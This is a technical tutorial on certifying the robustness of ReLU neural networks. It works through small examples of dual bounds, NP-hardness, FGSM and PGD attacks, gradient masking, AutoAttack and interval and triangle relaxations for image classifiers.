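# Certifying the robustness of ReLU networks with dual bounds

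## What a robustness certificate claims

Robustness certification means proving that a classifier gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. It is needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount, often too small for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies them. Many proposed defences did not last. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, note that attackers broke many of the defences submitted to one machine-learning conference before its reviewers had finished reviewing them. A certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses.

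Exact proofs of this kind can take a great deal of computation for the networks discussed here. Much of the field therefore relies on duality, a technique from optimisation theory that gives a guaranteed bound on a minimum without finding the minimum.

### Scores, margins and the ε-ball

A feedforward network passes its input $x$ through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds constants, and each hidden neuron then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function $\max(0, v)$. With $z_1 = x$, the whole computation is

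$$\hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max(0, \hat z_i).$$

The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one score per class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. A hidden neuron is "on" when its input $\hat z$ is positive, so it passes the value through, and "off" when it outputs zero.

"Close" usually means within the ε-ball, the set of all inputs that differ from $x$ by at most ε in every coordinate. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, every pixel may change by up to 0.1 in either direction, independently of the others. Mathematicians call this set an ℓ∞ ball, though its shape is a box. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), it is popular partly because linear inequalities describe it exactly.

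The margin against a rival class is the true class's score minus the rival's score. If the margin is positive for every rival, the answer is correct. The classifier is robust at $x$ if all margins stay positive over the whole ball, so certifying it means solving, for each rival class $j$,

$$\min_{x' \in \text{ball}} \; f_y(x') - f_j(x'),$$

where $y$ is the true class. Ten classes make nine such problems per input. Nobody needs their exact solutions, though. A number that provably lies below the minimum will do, and if that number is positive for every rival, the input has its certificate. A closely related quantity is the worst-case loss, the highest value that the training loss takes anywhere in the ball.

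A certificate covers only one input, one ε and one set of weights. Wong and Kolter point out that rotations and printed spectacle frames have also fooled image classifiers, and neither kind of change fits inside a small ε-ball. What a certificate establishes also depends on which class is used for $y$. When a network is in use, nobody knows the true label, so the test has to use the predicted class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks built to be certifiable, stresses that such a certificate shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. On labelled test data, the test can use the true class, and a certificate then establishes both stability and correctness.

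### Four error figures in a fixed order

Over a test set, four percentages describe how a network fares. The clean error is the share of inputs that it misclassifies with no perturbation. The attack error is the share that it misclassifies or that a given attack defeats. The true robust error is the share for which some point of the ε-ball is misclassified, whether or not anyone has found that point. The certified error is the share without a certificate. They always satisfy

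clean error ≤ attack error ≤ true robust error ≤ certified error.

The first inequality holds by definition. The second holds because a successful attack finds a misclassified point in the ball, which proves that the network is not robust at that input. The third holds because no valid proof of robustness exists for an input where the network is not robust, so all such inputs are counted as uncertified. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, use an attack for the lower bound and a dual certificate for the upper bound, because computing the true figure would mean solving the hard minimisation for every test input.

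Wong and Kolter's experiments used two attacks that follow the gradient of the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many. Their datasets included MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and HAR, a set of smartphone sensor readings labelled by human activity.

| Network | ε | Clean error | FGSM error | PGD error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
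| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.1 | 1.07% | 50.01% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, trained for certification | 0.1 | 1.80% | 3.93% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| HAR, trained for certification | 0.05 | 7.80% | 21.49% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

The table shows only that the true robust error of the second network lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. For the HAR network, the interval is just 0.38 percentage points wide. Certified error can mislead when read alone. The 100% in the first row could come from a perfectly robust network and a weak proof method, but the PGD column shows that this network is fragile. A better attack raises the lower end of the interval, and a tighter certificate reduces the upper end. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explicitly aims to narrow this interval. Wong and Kolter call the last column "robust error", although it is an upper bound on the true robust error.

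### The linear case and the dual norm

Without hidden layers the minimisation has an exact answer. Every score is then a linear function of the input, and so is the margin, $m(x) = w^\top x + d$, where $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Perturb the input by $\Delta$ with $|\Delta_i| \le \varepsilon$. Coordinate $i$ changes the margin by $w_i \Delta_i$, independently of all the others, and the worst choice is $\Delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which costs $\varepsilon |w_i|$. Adding up the coordinates gives

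$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} m(x+\Delta) = m(x) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. With $w = (3, -4)$ and ε = 0.1 the margin falls by 0.7. A linear classifier is therefore robust at $x$ exactly when each margin exceeds ε times the ℓ1 norm of its weights, and there is no gap between the certificate and the truth.

The ℓ1 norm appears because it is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm. For any norm, the dual norm of $w$ is the largest value of $w^\top \Delta$ over all $\Delta$ with norm at most 1. The Euclidean (ℓ2) norm is its own dual, so if the attacker's budget were a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1, the worst-case drop for the same weights would be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The dual bound that Wong and Kolter derive for deep networks also subtracts ε times an ℓ1 norm at the input layer. For a different kind of ball, only this norm changes, to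 the dual of the one that defines the ball.

### Two small networks

A pair of networks with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show what ReLUs do to this problem. Both take an input $(x_1, x_2)$ centred at (0.5, 0) with ε = 1, so $x_1$ runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and $x_2$ from −1 to 1. There is a single rival class, and the margin is

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2) + b, \qquad h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2 + t.$$

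Network A has $t = 2$ and $b = 4.1$. Network B has $t = 0$ and $b = 2.1$. Both margins equal 2.1 at the centre, since A gives 0.5 − 2.5 + 4.1 and B gives 0.5 − 0.5 + 2.1.

To find the minimum for network B, split the ball according to which neurons are on. Within each part the margin is linear.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Margin of B | Smallest value | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $2x_2 + 2.1$ | 0.1 | $x_2 = -1$, $x_1$ from 1 to 1.5 |
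| off | on | $2.1 - x_1 + x_2$ | 0.1 | (1, −1) |
| on | off | $2.1 + x_1 + x_2$ | 2.1 | the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ |
| off | off | 2.1 | 2.1 | everywhere |

In the second row, $h_1$ is off, so $x_1 \le -x_2$. Since $x_2$ is at least −1, $x_1$ is at most 1, and the margin is at least 2.1 − 1 − 1 = 0.1. The true minimum margin over all four parts is 0.1, so network B is robust, though barely.

Network A has the same minimum margin as B. Where $x_1 \ge x_2$, the two margins are identical because A's larger $b$ cancels the shift $t$. Everywhere else, B's margin is at least 2.1 and A's is larger still. The networks differ in how many neurons there are to split. A neuron's pre-activation bounds are numbers $l$ and $u$ between which its input must stay over the whole ball. If both bounds have the same sign, the neuron is stable, which means its ReLU acts as a plain linear function; otherwise it is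 unstable. In A, $h_2$ ranges from 0.5 to 4.5, so it is stable, and only $h_1$, which ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, is unstable. In B, both neurons range from −1.5 to 2.5, so both are unstable.

### Why hidden ReLUs make the problem hard

The method in the table works for any ReLU network. Once we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the network becomes linear. The conditions for that pattern are linear inequalities, so we can solve each case as a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints and for which fast algorithms exist. But a network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance that had 300 ReLUs each, which allows about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns. Its solver avoided checking them all by splitting on a neuron only when it had to, and many neurons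 never needed splitting.

No method can be fast on every network unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues argued this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some true-or-false assignment satisfies a list of three-part clauses such as "$X_1$ or not $X_2$ or $X_3$". One component of their proof was meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but it let every value in between pass. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

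Their construction is short enough to follow in full. Give the network one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of $n$ variables; this box is an ε-ball around (½, …, ½) with ε = ½. For each variable, two ReLUs compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac12)$, which is at most ½ and reaches ½ only when $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. For each clause, one more ReLU computes a penalty. For the clause above the penalty is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3)$, which at 0/1 inputs equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output $y$ is the sum of the variable terms minus all the penalties. So $y$ never exceeds $n/2$, and it reaches $n/2$ only at an assignment that satisfies every clause. Now let $n/2 - y$ be the margin of a classifier. It stays positive over the whole ball exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment, and a fast exact certifier would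 solve 3-SAT. (Strictly, finding a violation is the NP-complete half of the problem, and proving that none exists is its complement, which complexity theorists call coNP-complete.)

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and one output, whatever the input region, as long as it contains an open set. Shrinking ε helps with a particular network, since more of its neurons become stable, but it does not make the problem easy for networks in general. Approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard, according to Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They also show that enumerating a network's linear pieces is essentially the best possible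 algorithm in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT has no subexponential algorithm.

These are worst-case results, and a given network may be much easier to verify. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Stable neurons are linear and need no guessing, so only the number of unstable neurons matters in practice.

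### Weak duality on a small linear program

Duality avoids the search by asking for less. Take the second row of the table, where $h_1$ is off and $h_2$ is on, and suppose that nobody has solved it yet. The task is to minimise $2.1 - x_1 + x_2$ subject to, among other constraints,

$$-x_1 - x_2 \ge 0, \qquad x_2 \ge -1, \qquad -x_1 \ge -1.5.$$

Multiply these three inequalities by non-negative numbers $p$, $q$ and $r$ and add them. The result is another true inequality:

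$$-(p + r)\,x_1 + (q - p)\,x_2 \;\ge\; -q - 1.5\,r.$$

If the left side equals $-x_1 + x_2$, the right side bounds the part of the margin that varies. That requires $p + r = 1$ and $q - p = 1$, so $q = 1 + p$ and $r = 1 - p$. For any $p$ between 0 and 1, the margin is then at least $2.1 - q - 1.5r = 0.5p - 0.4$.

The multipliers are the dual variables. Any choice that meets the two equations is a feasible dual point and gives a valid lower bound on the margin on this part of the ball. With $p = 1$ the bound is 0.1, the exact minimum. With $p = 0.9$ it is 0.05, which is below the minimum but still proves that the margin is positive there. With $p = 0$ it is −0.4, which is too low to prove that.

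This is weak duality. In general, for the problem of minimising $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \ge b$, every vector $\lambda \ge 0$ with $A^\top \lambda = c$ satisfies

$$c^\top x = \lambda^\top A x \ge \lambda^\top b$$

for every allowed $x$. A careless choice of $\lambda$ costs tightness and never validity. For linear programs with a finite optimum the best dual point reaches that optimum, but there is no obligation to find it, and one can stop improving $\lambda$ at any moment and keep a valid bound. Dvijotham and colleagues use the same principle directly on the non-convex problem of the full network, where any choice of multipliers again gives a guaranteed bound. Wong and Kolter first replace the exponentially many patterns by one linear program that covers the whole ball, and then read off a feasible dual point from a single backward pass through a slightly modified network.

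### Sound and complete verifiers

A failed certificate does not show that a network lacks robustness. In the case $p = 0$, network B is robust, but the bound of −0.4 fails to prove it. Liu and colleagues describe verifiers by three possible answers: the property holds, it is violated, or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input where the network is not robust, and complete if it decides every input, given enough time. Even a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, so the usefulness of a sound but incomplete method depends on how often it answers "holds" and how much computation that takes.

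Reluplex and the dual bounds are both sound, but only Reluplex is complete, which requires a search that can grow exponentially. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) places the dual bounds in a wider family of incomplete verifiers that compute lower bounds on the margins from a relaxed version of the network. The member of this family that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which applies interval arithmetic layer by layer.

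Complete methods have improved a great deal since 2017, but the trade-off remains. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that they still often cannot solve hard instances within reasonable compute budgets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed to the competition for this reason, with 60 robustness questions about six convolutional image classifiers. All six had been trained with the aim of making them certifiable, yet complete verification of them was still so demanding that Kaulen calls it a major bottleneck for the field.

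## Attacking the network first with FGSM and PGD

Attacking an input before trying to certify it can avoid many futile certification attempts. A certificate has to cover every point of the ε-ball and every rival class, so a single misclassified point rules it out. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same asymmetry between an attacker, who needs only one method that works, and a defender, who has to show that none does. On Wong and Kolter's ordinarily trained MNIST network, the PGD error was 81.68% at ε = 0.1, so fewer than a fifth of the test inputs were worth trying to certify.

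### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method. Let $L(x)$ be the training loss at input $x$ with its true label, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which holds one slope per coordinate. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce $g$. For a small perturbation $\Delta$,

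$$L(x + \Delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top \Delta.$$

FGSM maximises the right-hand side exactly over the ball. The calculation is the one for linear classifiers, with the gradient in place of the weights and the sign reversed, because the attacker wants the loss to rise:

$$\Delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left( L(x) + g^\top \Delta \right) = L(x) + \varepsilon \|g\|_1.$$

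Tiny changes do so much damage because the ℓ1 norm sums the absolute slopes over all pixels. If an image has 784 pixels and the average absolute slope is 0.1, changing every pixel by 0.1 raises the linearised loss by 7.84, even though each pixel contributes only 0.01 on average.

FGSM is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, because the loss rises whenever the margin falls, so the error under attack equals the true robust error. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a deeper network with maxout units (a piecewise linear relative of the ReLU) misclassified 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits.

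The paper that introduced FGSM took the attack's success as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly near their inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, finding that an input and its FGSM example lie in different linear regions and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This dispute matters to a certifier mainly when the attack fails. If the attack succeeds, running the network on the perturbed input confirms the misclassification, however crude the linear approximation was.

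### Many steps with projection

Projected gradient descent replaces the one large step by several smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^t))\right),$$

where α is the step size and Π projects the point back onto the ball. For the ε-ball the projection is simple: any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to the nearest allowed value. (With images one also keeps each pixel within its valid range.) Each step applies the FGSM argument to a small box of radius α around the current point. The gradient is fresh every time, so it reflects the ReLUs that have switched on or off along the way.

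The point PGD reaches can depend on where it starts, because the loss surface may have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the ball. For a stronger attack, they restart several times and count the input as defeated if any run succeeds. To see how much the starting point mattered, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better points than PGD, but granted that isolated higher peaks could exist.

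### Both attacks on network A

The two attacks already behave differently on network A. Here both attacks lower the margin directly by stepping against its gradient. At the centre (0.5, 0), both neurons are on and the margin is $2x_2 + 2.1$, so its gradient is (0, 2). The slope in $x_1$ is zero because the two neurons' contributions cancel, so FGSM moves only $x_2$, from 0 to −1.

The linear approximation predicts a margin of 2.1 − 2 = 0.1 at the new point (0.5, −1), but the actual margin is 0 − 3.5 + 4.1 = 0.6. The prediction is too low because $h_1$ reaches zero when $x_2$ has decreased to −0.5, and from there the margin falls half as fast.

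PGD with step size 1 starts with the same move and then computes a new gradient. With $h_1$ off, the margin is $2.1 - x_1 + x_2$ and the gradient is (−1, 1), so the second step raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, reaching (1.5, −2). The projection moves this point back to (1.5, −1), where the margin is 0.5 − 4.5 + 4.1 = 0.1, the true minimum.

Changing the constant $b$ from 4.1 to 3.9 lowers every margin by 0.2. FGSM stops at a margin of 0.4 and finds no failure. PGD reaches a misclassified point with a margin of −0.1, so the altered network is not robust.

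The lowest margin a failed attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, so after FGSM on the original network A we know that no valid certificate can exceed 0.6. The attack gives no lower bound, and proving robustness requires one above zero. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the same point in terms of loss. Any attack gives a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and they call the shortfall the network's "obscurity" to that attack. Nobody can compute the shortfall directly, but one can often judge whether a given attack would have found a bad point if one existed.

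### Step size, number of steps, restarts and loss

Much of that judgement concerns the attack's settings. With α = 0.2 instead of 1, PGD on the original network A, starting from the centre, reaches a margin of 1.0 after three steps, 0.6 after four, 0.2 after five and 0.1 after six. A three-step run would do worse than FGSM. In general, the number of steps times α should be at least 2ε, the width of the ball, so that a coordinate can cross it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses α = ε/10 with 20 or 100 steps, and 20 steps are just enough to cross.

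Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3, so 40 steps move a pixel by at most 0.4 in a ball 0.6 wide. They used several settings to attack one network, which had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on inputs that an attack had already perturbed.

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy | Attack error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% | 4.4% |
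| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% | 8.2% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% | 10.7% |

Every row uses the same network, and the strongest setting measures more than twice the error that FGSM does. Twenty starts of 40 steps found more failures than one run of 100 steps, but used eight times as many steps in total.

Network B shows why restarts can help. Where $x_1 < x_2$, neuron $h_2$ is off, and the margin cannot fall below 2.1. A PGD run that starts there with steps shorter than 0.5 never switches $h_2$ on. It moves to the flat part of the margin, where the gradient is zero, and stops at 2.1, while runs from the rest of the ball reach the minimum of 0.1. The region where $x_1 < x_2$ makes up 28% of the ball, so one random start misses the minimum 28% of the time, and five independent starts all miss it about 0.2% of the time.

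The choice of loss can matter even more. With two classes and margin $m$, the cross-entropy loss used in training is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by $-1/(1 + e^m)$. If we multiply all of network A's scores by 1,000, no prediction changes, but the margin at the centre becomes 2,100, and a computer rounds $1/(1 + e^{2100})$ to zero. The computed gradient is then zero, so neither attack moves the input. An attack on the margin itself still works, because the margin's gradient is now (0, 2000) and has the same signs as before.

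Trained networks show the same effect. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. An improved form of PGD left the network with 79.67% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy loss, and 41.16% when it used a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing the scores by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective.

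### Masked gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. Several defences in 2017 and 2018 looked strong for this reason. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. They excluded defences that came with proofs. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, while staying within the perturbation limits set in the defences' own papers.

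The attackers worked around whatever made each defence's gradient unusable. Some defences passed the image through a step with no useful derivative, such as a filter meant to remove the perturbation. For these, the attackers ran the real defence on the forward pass and substituted a smooth approximation on the backward pass, often the identity function, since the filtered image resembles the original. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For defences that transform the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. When the gradient vanished or exploded inside a defence's long optimisation loop, they rewrote the problem in other variables. The six broken defences ended with accuracies between 0% and 9%.

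Uesato and colleagues reached the same conclusion with different attacks. They cut accuracy to about 10% or less on four of the five defences they studied. One of the four was a denoising network that had won a competition on adversarial defence. Its designers had tested it with adversarial images made for the undefended classifier, and it kept 75% accuracy against such images on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. Against two other defences they used SPSA, which needs no gradient because it estimates slopes from the network's outputs at randomly perturbed points. Four of their five defences were also among Athalye and colleagues' nine, so the two counts should not be added together. The overlap makes the findings more credible, because the two teams broke three of the shared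 defences with different attacks.

The fourth shared defence, adversarial training with PGD, held up in both studies. The network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a gradient-based attack. The SPSA attack was slightly weaker, leaving 51% accuracy, and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Adversarial training with FGSM is less dependable. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut their maxout network's FGSM error from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested the network with the same attack they had used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no robustness to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports the same failure in CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM at ε = 10/255, which had 0.00% accuracy under strong attack.

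Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- FGSM succeeds more often than PGD.
- An attack that sees only the network's outputs does better than one that uses its gradients.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Enlarging ε does not raise the success rate, or the attack fails on some inputs even with no limit on the perturbation.

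These checks can expose a weak evaluation, but passing them all proves nothing about points that no attack has tested. A year later, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) still wrote that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown to be incorrect.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test whose result did not depend on how well the evaluator tuned it. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as not robust if any of them succeeds.

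Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which is the negative margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant does not change this ratio, so the trick with the factor of 1,000 no longer works. The ensemble uses a variant of DLR that targets nine rival classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, also follows gradients but searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and may query the network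 up to 5,000 times per input.

AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 published networks without random components. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, the original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported accuracy.

Using several attacks matters because any one of them can fail badly. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 35.82% under Square Attack and 0% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. On MNIST, Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four attacks, reducing the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.56%, against 90.57% for both forms of Auto-PGD. By Athalye and colleagues' criteria, Square Attack's advantage is a mild symptom of masked gradients, even though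 the network has stood up well. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 47.04% to 44.04%. Mądry and colleagues' confidence in PGD was thus roughly justified for adversarially trained networks but badly misplaced for many others.

AutoAttack is still widely used. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it in a study of privacy. PGD alone can overestimate a network's robustness. One model in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommended it as a minimal test, and later attacks have outperformed it.

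### The strongest results on CIFAR-10

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, with AutoAttack as the standard test. Its best-known category is CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, about 0.031. The table gives the top entry and some others that show how far AutoAttack can be off:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
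|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

*MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operator that blocks small variations of a network's internal features around their mean. Blocked variations pass no useful gradient, and the operator seemed to raise accuracy under attack by 1.57 points. Auto-PGD combined with BPDA then reduced that accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% measured for the original network. This removes the apparent gain, but the two figures come from different attacks, so they do not establish that MeanSparse made the network worse.

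*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the first network in the table as number one. That network's attack error of 26.29% is a lower bound on its true robust error, and the attack results give no upper bound. RobustBench lists a provable accuracy for only one of its 99 entries, a small network with 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% provable accuracy. Whether certificates can be extended to large adversarially trained networks is a separate problem.

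Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the leading network using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. From many smaller training runs, they estimated how accuracy under attack grows with network size, data and computation. The estimated curve levels off near 90%, and they calculated that reaching that level by scaling alone would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations.

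They also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their network. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy on AutoAttack images is also about 90%, because around a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label. A picture of a horse, for example, had changed enough that people disagreed with the label "horse". The definition of true robust error assumes that the correct answer stays the same throughout the ball, so it counts a network as wrong on such an image even if its new answer matches what people see.

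## Computing a certified margin from the dual problem

When a strong attack fails on an input, the next step towards a certificate is to compute a lower bound on the margin against each rival class.

Wong and Kolter obtain this bound from one feasible dual point of a linear program. The program requires pre-activation bounds for every hidden neuron, which they first compute layer by layer, using the same backward pass that produces the dual point.

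### Interval arithmetic

The pre-activation bounds in the first hidden layer are exact and easy to compute because each neuron's input is a linear function of $x$. This input can change by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of the neuron's weights in either direction. In networks A and B, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ equals 0.5 at the centre and its weights have an ℓ1 norm of 2, so with ε = 1 it lies between −1.5 and 2.5.

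For later layers the simplest method is interval arithmetic. Suppose that each output $z_j$ of one layer lies within $r_j$ of a midpoint $m_j$. The inputs to the next layer then satisfy

$$Wm + b - |W|\,r \;\le\; \hat z \;\le\; Wm + b + |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives intervals for the next layer's outputs, and the calculation moves on. The whole of it costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

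In network B, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$ both lie between 0 and 2.5. The smallest margin these intervals allow is 0 − 2.5 + 2.1 = −0.4. In network A, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$ lies between 0.5 and 4.5, so the smallest margin allowed is again 0 − 4.5 + 4.1 = −0.4. The true minimum is 0.1 in both networks.

The bound is too low because no input produces both extremes. $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$ reaches its maximum only at (1.5, −1), where $h_1$ is 0.5, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$ is 0.5 and not 0. Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each neuron and does not account for their dependence on the same input.

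The error grows with each additional layer. Wong and Kolter built a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs, and searched a small ball of inputs by brute force. The first output stayed within [1.81, 1.85], while layer-by-layer intervals gave [−11.68, 13.47], which is about 600 times as wide. For the second output, brute force gave [−1.33, −1.29] and the intervals gave [−16.36, 11.48].

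A rough estimate explains these widths. Each neuron after the first hidden layer receives 100 inputs, with weights whose average absolute value is about 0.08. Interval arithmetic adds the absolute values, so 100 intervals of equal width produce one that is 8 times as wide. About half of the neurons are off and contribute nothing, which reduces the factor to about 4. At ε = 0.05, the first layer's intervals have half-widths of about 0.056. Four more layers multiply this by 4⁴ = 256, giving about 14, close to the half-widths of 12.6 and 13.9 for the layerwise intervals above. The real outputs vary far less because the contributions of weights with opposite signs mostly cancel.

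Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, observed a similar decline in another layerwise method, which multiplies the norms of the weight matrices. They measured the certified radius, the largest ε at which a method can still certify a given input. On MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the product of norms gave an average radius of 0.00263 with two layers, 0.00007 with three and 0.00001 with four. Their own method, Fast-Lin, which produces the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's, gave averages of 0.0308, 0.0222 and 0.0082 at the same depths.

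### The triangle relaxation and the linear program

A better bound has to keep track of how neurons depend on each other. Linear equations between the layers do this exactly, and only the ReLUs stand in the way. For a stable neuron the ReLU is itself linear: the output $z$ equals the input $\hat z$ if $l \ge 0$, and equals 0 if $u \le 0$. For an unstable neuron, Wong and Kolter replace the equation $z = \max(0, \hat z)$ by three inequalities:

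$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad (u - l)\,z \le u\,(\hat z - l).$$

If we plot $z$ against $\hat z$, these three lines enclose a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Two of its sides are the ReLU's graph, and the third is the line joining the graph's end points. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) includes a proof that no smaller convex region contains the graph. Wong and Kolter note that an earlier complete verifier, Planet, had used the triangle as one step of a larger search.

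For $l = -1.5$ and $u = 2.5$, the upper line is $0.625\,(\hat z + 1.5)$, with slope $u/(u-l) = 2.5/4 = 0.625$. The triangle is tallest at $\hat z = 0$, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the relaxation allows any value up to $u|l|/(u-l) = 0.9375$.

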